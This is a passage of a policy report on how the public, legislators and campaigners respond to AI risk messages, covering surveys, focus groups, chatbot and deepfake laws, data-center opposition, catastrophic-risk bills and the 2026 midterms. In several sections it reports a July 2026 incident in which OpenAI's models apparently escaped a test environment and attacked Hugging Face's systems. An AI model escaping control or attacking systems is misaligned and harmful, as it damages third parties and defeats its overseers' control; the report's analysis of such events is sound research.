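The frightening article raised people's ratings of the risk most. After reading it, 9% of people called the risk of extinction "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. It also increased support for a six-month pause in AI development more than the other articles did. But all three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, with no significant difference between them. One reason may be that the hopeful article gave people more confidence that regulation would work. This fits research showing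 that fear appeals work better when people also believe the remedy will work.

The study used only one article for each emotional tone, so some other difference between the articles could explain these results. The student also tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses. The frightening and hopeful articles slightly increased people's intention to read more about AI risk or discuss it, but nobody checked whether they did.

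A newer study found that a warning can change some opinions about AI without clearly changing others. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 97 Americans between January and May 2026, before and after they read excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks and major social harms. Afterwards, participants had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The data on safety testing were about 37 times as likely if opinions had changed as if they had not. But the evidence was inconclusive on whether participants had become more afraid of humans losing control of AI, a risk central to many arguments about catastrophe.

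This part of the study had no comparison group, because Hou and colleagues mainly wanted to check that a text could change opinions at all. They also asked different questions about control and safety testing before and after the reading, which could have affected the results. In their main experiment, 718 people read neutral explanations of AI. Some versions described AI systems in human terms, such as thinking and deciding, and others avoided such language. The wording made little difference to people's opinions, which suggests that the content of a message matters more than whether it makes AI sound human.

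Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, studied a much longer presentation. Their hour-long event at Harvard in March 2026 was about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a short talk. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions.

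Before and after the event, 89 people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanently disempower humanity. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Afterwards, 29 people gave a higher estimate, 6 gave a lower one and 54 gave the same one. People new to the subject changed most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

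The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title. Its median estimate before the talk was about 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The Harvard question also asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without outside interference, which may have raised the audience's estimates. The comparison leaves out roughly half of the 180 or so people who attended, and those who did answer may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker.

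Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, a difference of about three people. In another survey, in 2024, only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement. The event may well have persuaded some newcomers, but it is weak evidence of how people who would never attend such a talk would react.

### Why some people reject warnings of extinction

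The statement in the Harvard survey came from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). Hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders signed it in May 2023. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a national survey soon afterwards, 59% of Americans agreed with it and 26% disagreed.

Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* analyzed the written explanations of 342 Americans who rejected the statement, some of whom gave more than one reason.

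| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| People will control AI | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5% |
| The idea is science fiction | 3% |

Many people objected to the comparison with nuclear war or pandemics, and others thought climate change was more urgent. Some of them might have accepted a warning that did not rank AI beside these dangers. One participant thought catastrophe was far off because Apple's voice assistant, Siri, could not even take dictation reliably.

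A real incident could weaken some of these objections more than others. An AI system breaking out of a test environment would be evidence against claims that AI is not yet dangerous, that people will always control it and that it is incapable of serious harm. At most 35% of those who disagreed gave one of these reasons. Such a breach would not show that AI matters more than climate change or nuclear war, so it might make a catastrophe more believable without making it a higher priority. The high concern and low salience in the autumn polls fit this pattern.

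The explanations are only a rough guide. Rethink Priorities did not weight the sample to represent the country, and respondents may not know the real reasons for their opinions. They also wrote their answers in 2023, when AI systems were much less capable.

### Executives' warnings and a real incident

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) comes closest to testing the breach as a message. The firm held focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on July 28 and 29 and again on August 13 and 20. In a dial test, participants listen to a message and turn a dial to show how they react to each part.

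In July, the script supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of the breach. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that a danger participants had earlier considered speculative now seemed real to both liberals and conservatives.

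Widespread distrust of AI company leaders may help explain the July result, but it can't by itself explain why liberals found these leaders more convincing than conservatives did. The leaders may have confirmed what many liberals already suspected about AI.

Besides the account of the breach, two other things changed between July and August, and either could have affected the reaction. The new script included an admission that AI risk can sound like science fiction, and participants responded by mentioning films such as *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Engagious also replaced a weak argument that AI makes people dumber with a more successful one that it is dehumanizing.

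Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts, and a few focus groups can't show how the whole country would react. One frightened or skeptical participant can also influence the rest of the group. Engagious was looking for a message that would win support for safety rules, so it had a reason to welcome this result. But it says it had not expected to need a real incident, which makes the finding somewhat more credible.

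The breach also never appeared alone. The August script began with jobs, data centers and harm to children, then described the breach, turned to future catastrophes and ended with proposed laws. If the order matters, a news report that described the breach without first covering present problems might persuade fewer people.

Still, conservatives' reaction supports the possibility that their concern about extinction has not risen nationally because many have not heard about the breach. They may also hear competing arguments outside a focus group. Some conservative men worried that rules would restrain the United States but not China, and most of them wanted a binding international agreement.

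Trippenbach and colleagues had already seen signs that real incidents draw attention to regulation. Google searches for "AI extinction" rose briefly in May 2023, when the CAIS statement appeared, but searches for "AI regulation" stayed very low and didn't rise noticeably until August 2025, as people read about the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine, which the researchers discuss as a harm linked to a chatbot. The researchers caution that searches are volatile and don't necessarily predict sustained mobilization, but the timing fits what Engagious found with a very different kind of incident.

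### Comparing the results by outcome

Arranging the main results by what the researchers measured makes some of the disagreements easier to understand.

| Outcome | Message | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe, 1–5 | Five headlines about extinction | 0.25 to 0.28 points higher |
| Estimated chance of extinction or disempowerment | An hour-long event | 6 percentage points higher in a self-selected audience |
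| AI's expected effects on daily life, 1–7 | An article on everyday risks | 0.80 points more negative |
| Importance of federal regulation, 1–7 | The same article | 0.21 points higher |
| Support for Democrats | Populist videos about AI | A larger gain than from other topics |
| Most compelling message | 18 messages in competition | Jobs and children highest, extinction lowest |
| Political action | – | No reported result |

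Extinction messages came last in the ranking, yet texts about extinction changed people's beliefs in several experiments. Both results can be true, because a message can persuade some people and still seem less compelling than a message about jobs. To compare the two messages properly, researchers would have to show each to a different group and measure both groups' support for the same law. Hoes and Gilardi came close, since some of their participants read about extinction and others about present harms, but their main results don't compare the two groups' support for regulation.

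The best message may also depend on the policy. In July, Engagious found that people supported all six of its proposed measures, whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. These included government safety tests, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" to turn off AI in a crisis. A campaign for such measures may not need to convince anyone that AI could end humanity. A pause in AI development is a more drastic step, and in the experiment with 1,200 Americans, the most frightening article increased support for it the most.

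As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a randomized test of a message about the breach. A useful test would give one group the executives' warnings, another a factual account of the breach, and a third the same events presented as hypothetical. If the hypothetical account worked as well as the factual one, people would be responding to a vivid story rather than to evidence that AI systems had actually escaped control.

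A month later, the researchers could invite everyone to write to Congress and deliver the letters, as Goldwert and colleagues did in their climate experiment. If 5% of people normally wrote, each group would need about 2,200 people for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 7%. Three groups would need about 6,600 people, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

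## Which AI harms have led to laws, lawsuits and protest

In the autumn of 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two AI safety laws two weeks apart. SB 243 regulates companion chatbots, programs that act as a user's friend or partner, and followed the suicides of two teenagers. SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes, though no such catastrophe had happened. Legislators therefore sometimes act before anyone has been harmed, though victims may still make a law quicker to pass, stricter or more popular.

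The table compares four AI issues. The times run from the first event to the first law listed.

| Issue | First event | Organizers | Main demands | Law or order | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots and suicide | Death of Sewell Setzer, February 2024 | Parents and child-safety groups | Damages and safeguards for minors | SB 243, October 2025 | 20 months |
| Sexual deepfakes | Fake nude pictures of Texas students, October 2023 | Victims, their parents and two senators | Quick removal and criminal penalties | TAKE IT DOWN Act, May 2025 | 19 months |
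| Data centers | No single event | Residents and environmental groups | Bans, pauses and an end to tax breaks | New York's pause, July 2026 | – |
| Catastrophic risk | Pause letter, March 2023 | Researchers, nonprofits and a few legislators | A pause, or safety rules | SB 53, September 2025 | 30 months |

The concrete harms led to laws sooner, but the comparison depends on the starting date and on what counts as a response. In October 2023, only seven months after the pause letter, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

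### Chatbots and teenage suicide

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google that October. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused his death.

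Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in late August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility. Within weeks of the lawsuit, the company introduced parental controls, and Raine's father and Garcia testified before a Senate subcommittee. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children who use their chatbots. In October, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed banning companion chatbots for minors.

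Searches for "AI regulation" rose as news of the lawsuit spread. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that this happened because people can easily imagine losing a child, while few have any experience that resembles an AI takeover. But the rise can't explain why California wrote SB 243, because state senator Steve Padilla introduced the bill in January 2025, with Garcia's support, and it passed the state Senate before the Raines sued. Their case may have helped the bill win the final vote and the governor's signature.

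SB 243 requires companies to tell users that a companion chatbot is not human if users might otherwise be misled, and to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. Every three hours, companies must also remind users they know are minors to take a break. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue. On the day Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. Newsom said the bill might amount to a total ban for minors.

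### Sexual deepfakes

In October 2023 a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, used AI to make fake nude pictures of her and other girls and spread them on Snapchat. The company removed them about nine months later, after Senator Ted Cruz's office intervened. By then Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, had proposed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. It makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images, including images made with AI, without consent, and gives websites 48 hours to remove them after a victim complains.

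The Senate passed the bill without opposition and the House by 409 to 2. Berry and other victims campaigned for it, as did Melania Trump. Digital rights groups warned that people could abuse the 48-hour rule to get lawful material removed, but Meta, Google and other large companies supported the bill. Removing such pictures costs these companies little, and almost every state already had a law against sharing real intimate images without consent, so Congress was extending a familiar crime to AI-generated ones.

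In both cases, most of the effort behind the law came from a few families, legislators and advocacy groups. Suing a company or testifying about a dead child is very hard on the person who does it, but neither law followed a mass movement.

### Local opposition to data centers

Opposition to data centers has come closer to mass mobilization. Residents worry about noise, water use, land and higher electricity bills. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) connects this opposition to a fight that Black environmental organizers have waged for years. In Memphis, for example, residents of mostly Black neighborhoods have fought the gas turbines that power a data center owned by Elon Musk's xAI.

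On June 4, 2026, New York's legislature passed a one-year pause on certain permits for large data centers, by 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. On July 14, without first acting on the bill, Governor Kathy Hochul issued an executive order that imposed the first statewide pause in the country. She cited utility bills and natural resources, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hochul to sign one-year ban on data center construction* (2026).

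The law firm article *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* explains that the order stops state officials from reviewing incomplete permit applications for data centers that can use at least 50 megawatts, while another agency studies their environmental effects. This is narrower than the ban on construction that news reports described. Hochul signed the order two days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach of its systems, so the breach played no part in the decision.

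New York's pause on new data centers seemed to sacrifice little because the state had hardly any of them (Izaguirre, 2026, *New York, a state without nearly any data centers*). But it may have given up a lot of future construction. According to the law firm Linklaters, developers had asked to connect data centers that would use nearly 12 gigawatts in total, enough for 240 facilities at the order's threshold, though many of those requests might never have led to a building.

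Arizona's governor signed a three-year halt on new sales tax breaks for data centers in June, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026). Linklaters counted more than 300 bills on data centers across the country. Most of these were proposals, and it is hard to tell from the count how many will pass.

On November 3, local voters in ten states decided 41 measures about data centers and chose restrictions or bans in all but one (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Voters in Conneaut, Defiance and two other Ohio towns banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, and five towns banned all data centers. Some of the Illinois measures were only advisory.

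Towns with organized opponents are more likely to hold such a vote, so the result probably overstates national opposition. Still, an October poll by Bowling Green State University found that 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new construction.

This opposition to data centers may do little to reduce catastrophic risk. A company that can't build in Conneaut can build elsewhere, and the AI it trains there will be just as capable. Widespread bans could slow AI development by making computing power scarcer, but most of the complaints are about how data centers affect people nearby.

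### Laws on catastrophic risk

More than 30,000 people eventually signed the March 2023 pause letter, but no major developer stopped training its models. The shorter statement on extinction came out that May. These warnings did influence officials, even without mass protests. Britain held the first international summit on AI safety in November 2023, and Biden issued his executive order on AI shortly before it. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks".

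California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to test for catastrophic dangers, hire auditors and be able to shut a model down. Supporters included prominent AI scientists, Hollywood actors and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress opposed it. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, arguing that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of how people used them, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous.

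Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. They recommended making companies disclose more, and Wiener based much of a new bill, SB 53, on their work. Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The law requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which Hochul signed that December, is similar.

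Both laws reached the governor through the work of legislators, researchers and nonprofits, and through negotiations with companies. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that elites and institutions largely determine policy in this way when the public does not rank an issue highly. They see this as a reason to mobilize people, because technology companies tend to win such negotiations.

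The laws' reporting rules give some support to that worry. After the July 2026 breach, Booth found that neither law had required OpenAI to disclose it. Companies must report an incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, said the version the legislature passed would have required disclosure. He blamed the change on lobbying by OpenAI, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and others. Bores had an interest in defending his original bill, but the high threshold is in the law. The final rules exempt most of the small incidents that might give legislators the early warning of catastrophe they wanted.

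### The size of the protests

Groups that protest against catastrophic AI risk remain small. In June 2025, about 60 people protested outside Google DeepMind's London office with PauseAI, which wants to halt development of the most powerful systems. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that around 1,000 people attended PauseAI's rally on November 21, 2026, while Anadolu's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* reports hundreds of marchers in London that weekend. Even the higher figure is about a thousandth of the highest estimate for the 1982 nuclear freeze demonstration in New York.

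Turnout has been lower at some American protests. About two dozen people joined a "Stop the AI Race" rally outside a San Francisco technology conference on September 17, while the industry was issuing public warnings (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). The next month, activists around the country called for a freeze on rapid AI development and for new rules from Congress (KQED, *Freeze AI Now*).

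Protests increasingly combine different complaints. On December 5, hundreds of people marched through London with giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, in a protest that the environmental group Extinction Rebellion helped organize. They demanded both urgent regulation of AI and a halt to new data centers, so we can't tell from the turnout which demand drew them.

The breach and the warnings may have contributed to the growth since 2025, but the groups also had another year to recruit. Even after the breach, far more people took political action against data centers than against the risk of extinction. But the two kinds of action take different amounts of effort. Someone already at the polls can vote on a local measure in a few minutes, while residents of an American town can't stop superintelligence with a local vote.

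### What governments did after the breach

Federal officials began several efforts after July 2026, but Congress had not passed a law on catastrophic AI risk by early December. The table groups the main steps by how far each had progressed.

| Step | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405, on independent checks of AI | September | Enacted |
| Federal framework for testing new models | Finalized in August | Voluntary |
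| White House accord with six AI companies | September 29 | Voluntary |
| Super Intelligence Force | October | Created by the president |
| House "kill switch" bill | July | Proposed |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's federal testing program | Renewed push in September | Proposed |
| SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills | New or revised by December | Proposed |

By July 23, two days after OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, House members had unveiled a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September, Hawley and Blumenthal asked for a vote on a testing program they had first proposed a year before. They wrote that attacks by rogue agents had removed "lingering doubts" about what such agents could do (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The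 same article describes several other joint efforts by Republicans and Democrats.

Such drafts fit Birkland's view that events speed up existing proposals more often than they create new ones. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte had also published a draft before the breach. It would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

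Congress had other influences besides the breach. In early September a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and warned that the race to build self-improving AI could end in human extinction. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites unnamed people who say the resignation largely motivated talks on a safety bill among Klobuchar, Cruz and the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune. So an abstract warning could still influence powerful people directly. Coxon's resignation also gave journalists a specific person and a sacrifice to report.

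*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by the end of the month. House Speaker Mike Johnson had signaled that the House would not act before the election, and Trump had dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as a hoax. Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI's part in the breach and held a hearing on September 30, where he called for new AI rules. That position put him at odds with much of his party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). He was also preparing a bill to make companies liable for attacks by their AI agents.

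The administration preferred agreements with companies. On June 2, before the breach, Trump had ordered a voluntary framework for the most capable models (Greenberg Traurig, *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models*, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finalized the framework in August but had not published it by September. More than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked to see it.

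On September 29, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). An executive order the same day replaced the government's term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). In October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). By December, the force had given developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

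*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) gives that deadline and compares the three main bills in Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval before release. SAFE would put government testers inside AI companies and could limit how fast developers increase their models' capabilities, but most of its rules would take effect only after 18 months. None of the bills would override stronger state laws, unlike Trahan and Obernolte's first draft. SAFE was the only one with sponsors from both parties.

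California went further than Congress and passed its two bills. SB 813 provides for independent organizations to assess new models, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. Legislators introduced both bills in early 2025, before the breach, so it did not inspire them, though it may have helped them pass. The deadlines for setting up the two systems are in 2028 and 2029.

No federal law had followed the breach, but less than five months had passed, which was too soon to conclude that none would. The 1937 drug poisonings led to a change in the law after eight and a half months, and meat inspectors published their new rule three and a half years after the hamburger outbreak.

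### The November 2026 midterms

AI was more visible in the midterms than its low ranking among voters' concerns would suggest. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress and that opposition to data centers helped shape important races. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after calling his opponent "the face of data centers". Gina Hinojosa, who won the Texas governor's race, had called for a pause on building data centers, and the state's new senator, James Talarico, wanted to end their sales tax exemption.

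Organizers also linked data centers to older grievances. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) quotes an organizer in El Paso who said that rural voters resented officials for closing schools while giving billions to data centers. The Texas tax break for data centers is projected to cost close to $3.3 billion.

Super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited money on elections, spent $79 million to support AI or to regulate it (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, wants light federal rules that override state laws. Public First, which Anthropic backs, wants stronger safeguards.

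Their largest fight was over Bores, who ran for Congress in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, together nearly 30% of the national total. Bores lost the primary to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is a poor measure of whether voters wanted regulation. It does show that a candidate who supported AI safety could win despite the industry's spending on the race, although none of the reported attacks targeted Lasher.

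In South Carolina, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham, who lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". The side backed by cryptocurrency and AI groups lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*). But most of that money came from the cryptocurrency industry, which also spent $64 million against Brown in Ohio (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). Many of the losing candidates were Republicans in a good year for Democrats, so they might have lost even without AI companies' support.

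The local measures are better evidence of what voters thought about AI's infrastructure, since each concerned only data centers. They show that voters opposed having one nearby, not that they feared extinction. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the AI groups changed tactics as the election approached, in response to a backlash in both parties.

### Why the outcomes differed

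Comparing Newsom's decisions holds the governor constant, but the bills differed in both the type of harm they addressed and how strict they were.

| | Mostly disclosure and safety procedures | Stronger limits on companies |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to children from chatbots | SB 243: signed | AB 1064: vetoed |
| Catastrophic risk | SB 53: signed | SB 1047: vetoed |

Newsom signed the milder bill and vetoed the stricter one for both kinds of harm. He vetoed AB 1064 despite the deaths of two teenagers, and signed SB 53 although there were no victims of the harm it addressed. How much a bill required of companies fits all four decisions, while the presence or absence of a concrete victim fits only two. Four bills are too few to prove that strictness decided the outcome, and they differed in other ways.

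The cost to companies also helps explain what they lobbied against. Large companies could support the TAKE IT DOWN Act because it cost them little, and Anthropic could support SB 53 because the company already published a safety plan. Lobbying worked less well on data centers, where local voters could decide and would pay much of the construction cost through their electricity bills. By September 2026 OpenAI was urging Congress to pass safety requirements, so the industry no longer lobbied as a bloc.

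The law also treats past and future harm differently. A parent can sue over a child's death under old rules on negligence and defective products, and the court can make a company hand over internal documents. Federal courts generally require an injury that is actual or imminent, so people generally cannot sue over an AI catastrophe they fear may happen someday. Lawsuits therefore follow concrete harms even if the public fears catastrophes more. The breach injured Hugging Face, but the company reported it to the police and then worked with OpenAI on an investigation instead of leading a campaign against OpenAI.

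Bereaved parents can campaign as well as sue. Garcia, who is a lawyer, kept campaigning for more than a year, much as parents did after the 1993 hamburger outbreak. Some legislators dismiss researchers' warnings about extinction as a disguised business interest, but a parent's testimony is harder to dismiss that way. Victims' families may therefore matter because they become persistent, credible organizers, even if a victim's name and photograph alone do not make strangers more generous.

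Concern for children has also protected laws about other dangers. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, had briefly agreed to a compromise on the ban but rejected it, partly because it could weaken protections for children. The ban might have blocked SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which had not yet been signed. That December, Trump ordered his staff to draft a federal law overriding many state AI laws. He told them to spare those on child safety and, for the most part, on data centers, but made no such exception for laws on catastrophic risk.

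Some concrete harms from AI have led to little change, even with a named victim, an identifiable cause and national news coverage. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Uber stopped its tests there and prosecutors charged the car's safety driver, but Congress passed no law on self-driving cars in the next seven years. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his young daughters because face recognition software had wrongly matched him to a thief. His lawsuit led the city to restrict how its police use the software, but no federal law followed.

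## Whether linking AI catastrophe to present incidents informs or misleads

People who want laws against catastrophic AI risk can cite a present harm as evidence that something much worse may happen, as senators did with the attack on Hugging Face. Or they can campaign on the harm itself, hoping that laws against it will also make a catastrophe less likely. An incident can build a lot of support and still be poor evidence that a catastrophe may happen. Both uses rely on the public reacting more strongly to concrete harms than to hypothetical ones, and scholars disagree about whether that reaction is a mistake.

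### Probability neglect and availability cascades

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Probability Neglect* (2002) that when a possible outcome provokes strong emotion, people concentrate on how bad it would be and give too little attention to how likely it is. His clearest evidence is an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. They asked people to imagine a study that carried some chance of either a $20 penalty or a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and to say how much they would pay to avoid taking part. The table gives the median answers.

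| Bad outcome | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

If avoiding a nearly certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance of one should be worth about 10 cents, but people offered about $7. However, the shock was hypothetical, and each person saw only one probability, so they could not compare. It is also harder to work out 1% of a shock than 1% of $20, so the result may have as much to do with arithmetic as with fear.

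Sunstein ran his own test with 83 law students, asking how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was either 1 in a million or 1 in 100,000, and some students also read a gruesome description of the cancer. The tenfold increase in risk raised the average offer from $71 to $194 (173%) among students who did not read the description, and from $133 to $241 (81%) among those who did. Sunstein calls this result "highly suggestive", though he reports that the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. In dollars, the increases were nearly the same, at $123 and $108.

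People have trouble with small probabilities even when they feel little emotion. In one study Sunstein cites, participants would pay about the same to insure against a 1 in 100,000 risk as against a 1 in 10 million risk. In another, they treated risks below some threshold as zero and paid far more than the expected loss for protection against risks above it. It can be sensible for one person to ignore a small risk, but not for a government, because if 200 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk, about 400 of them will be harmed.

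Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran used the term "availability cascades" to explain how alarm spreads through a whole country. Someone who knows little about a danger takes other people's worry as evidence, and by repeating it makes the danger easier for others to recall. Doubters keep quiet to avoid seeming callous, and campaigners or journalists may deliberately speed up the process. Soon many people are convinced, although the evidence has hardly changed. Alar was one of their examples. In *The Laws of Fear*, a review of Slovic's work, Sunstein (2001) concluded that sensible policy should follow statistical evidence and not ordinary people's judgments.

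Yet Sunstein advises a government that wants to raise concern about a genuine danger to describe the worst case instead of giving statistics. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, he adds that availability can be "the solution, not the problem", because people are far more likely to protect themselves when reminded of cases where things went wrong. By this reasoning, connecting the Hugging Face breach with a possible catastrophe would be justified if the catastrophe is a genuine danger, but people disagree about whether it is.

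### Values and trust

Slovic has long argued that when people consider whether a risk is voluntary, fair and controllable, as well as how many it kills, they are not simply making mistakes about numbers. Sunstein accepts that these qualities matter but doubts that they explain most disagreements between experts and the public. He thinks many of those disagreements arise because people overlook probability.

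In one study Sunstein cites, people read about either nuclear waste or radon, a natural radioactive gas. Even when the risk was identical, those who read about nuclear waste felt more threatened and were more willing to act. The difference was almost as large as the effect of making the risk 4,000 times greater. Sunstein attributes this to emotion, but it is hard to tell emotion from reasonable judgment here. Companies and governments produce nuclear waste, and it is reasonable to demand more of an organization that imposes a danger on people than of nature, and to doubt its assurances if it has lied before. Anger at an AI company over a teenager's death could be reasonable for the same reasons.

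Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, built a broader theory on this idea. His *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation* compares three accounts of how people judge risks.

- **Rational weigher:** People weigh costs and benefits reasonably well, and their emotions merely follow from the result.
- **Irrational weigher:** People lack the time and information to calculate, so they rely on emotion, which leads to systematic errors. Kahan associates this account with Sunstein.
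- **Cultural evaluator:** People ask whether tolerating or restricting an activity fits their values, and emotion helps them see the answer.

Kahan defends the third account, drawing on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's view that emotions are judgments of value. Someone who grieves for a lost friend is responding accurately to the loss of something they value, not miscalculating.

The dispute affects who should make the rules. Sunstein wants to give more authority to experts who are insulated from politics. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005), in *Fear of Democracy*, object that this would not only correct factual errors but also separate the law from citizens' ideas of a good society. They concede that this separation might be the best argument *for* Sunstein's plan, since it could protect the law from bitter fights between rival cultures. Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, replies that cultural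 differences themselves arise from people's limited ability to process information, partly because people are influenced by those around them. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, answer that a genuine commitment to democracy forbids simply dismissing the public's judgments.

Much of this disagreement disappears if we separate how bad an outcome is from how likely it is. Values can justify treating a death caused by a company's negligence as worse than an accidental one, but they can't change how likely an AI catastrophe is. If liberals and conservatives estimate the chance that AI will escape human control differently, at least one group must be wrong. Trust is harder to classify because it affects judgments of both badness and likelihood. A person who distrusts AI companies may resent the risks they take and also have good reason to think those risks are higher than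 the companies admit.

### What people can learn from past harm

There is also a case for concentrating on concrete harms that doesn't depend on emotion. Investigators can find the cause of a past harm, count its victims and later check whether a remedy worked, but they can do none of this for an event that has never occurred.

The two hazards invented at the start of this report show why that matters. One kills 200 people every year, and the other has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of killing all 8 billion people. Suppose $10 million would halve deaths from the first hazard, saving 100 lives a year. To save as many lives in expectation, the same money would have to cut the probability of the second by one part in 8,000. If it cut that probability by one part in a million, it would save 0.8 expected lives a year. Someone who spends the money on the smaller hazard may therefore be choosing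 the better remedy rather than ignoring scale.

The 1-in-10,000 estimate could also be badly wrong. Anyone can describe a way everybody might die, and a government that always acted on the largest expected loss would let whoever made the most extravagant claim set its priorities. It is reasonable to ask for some evidence that the danger is real.

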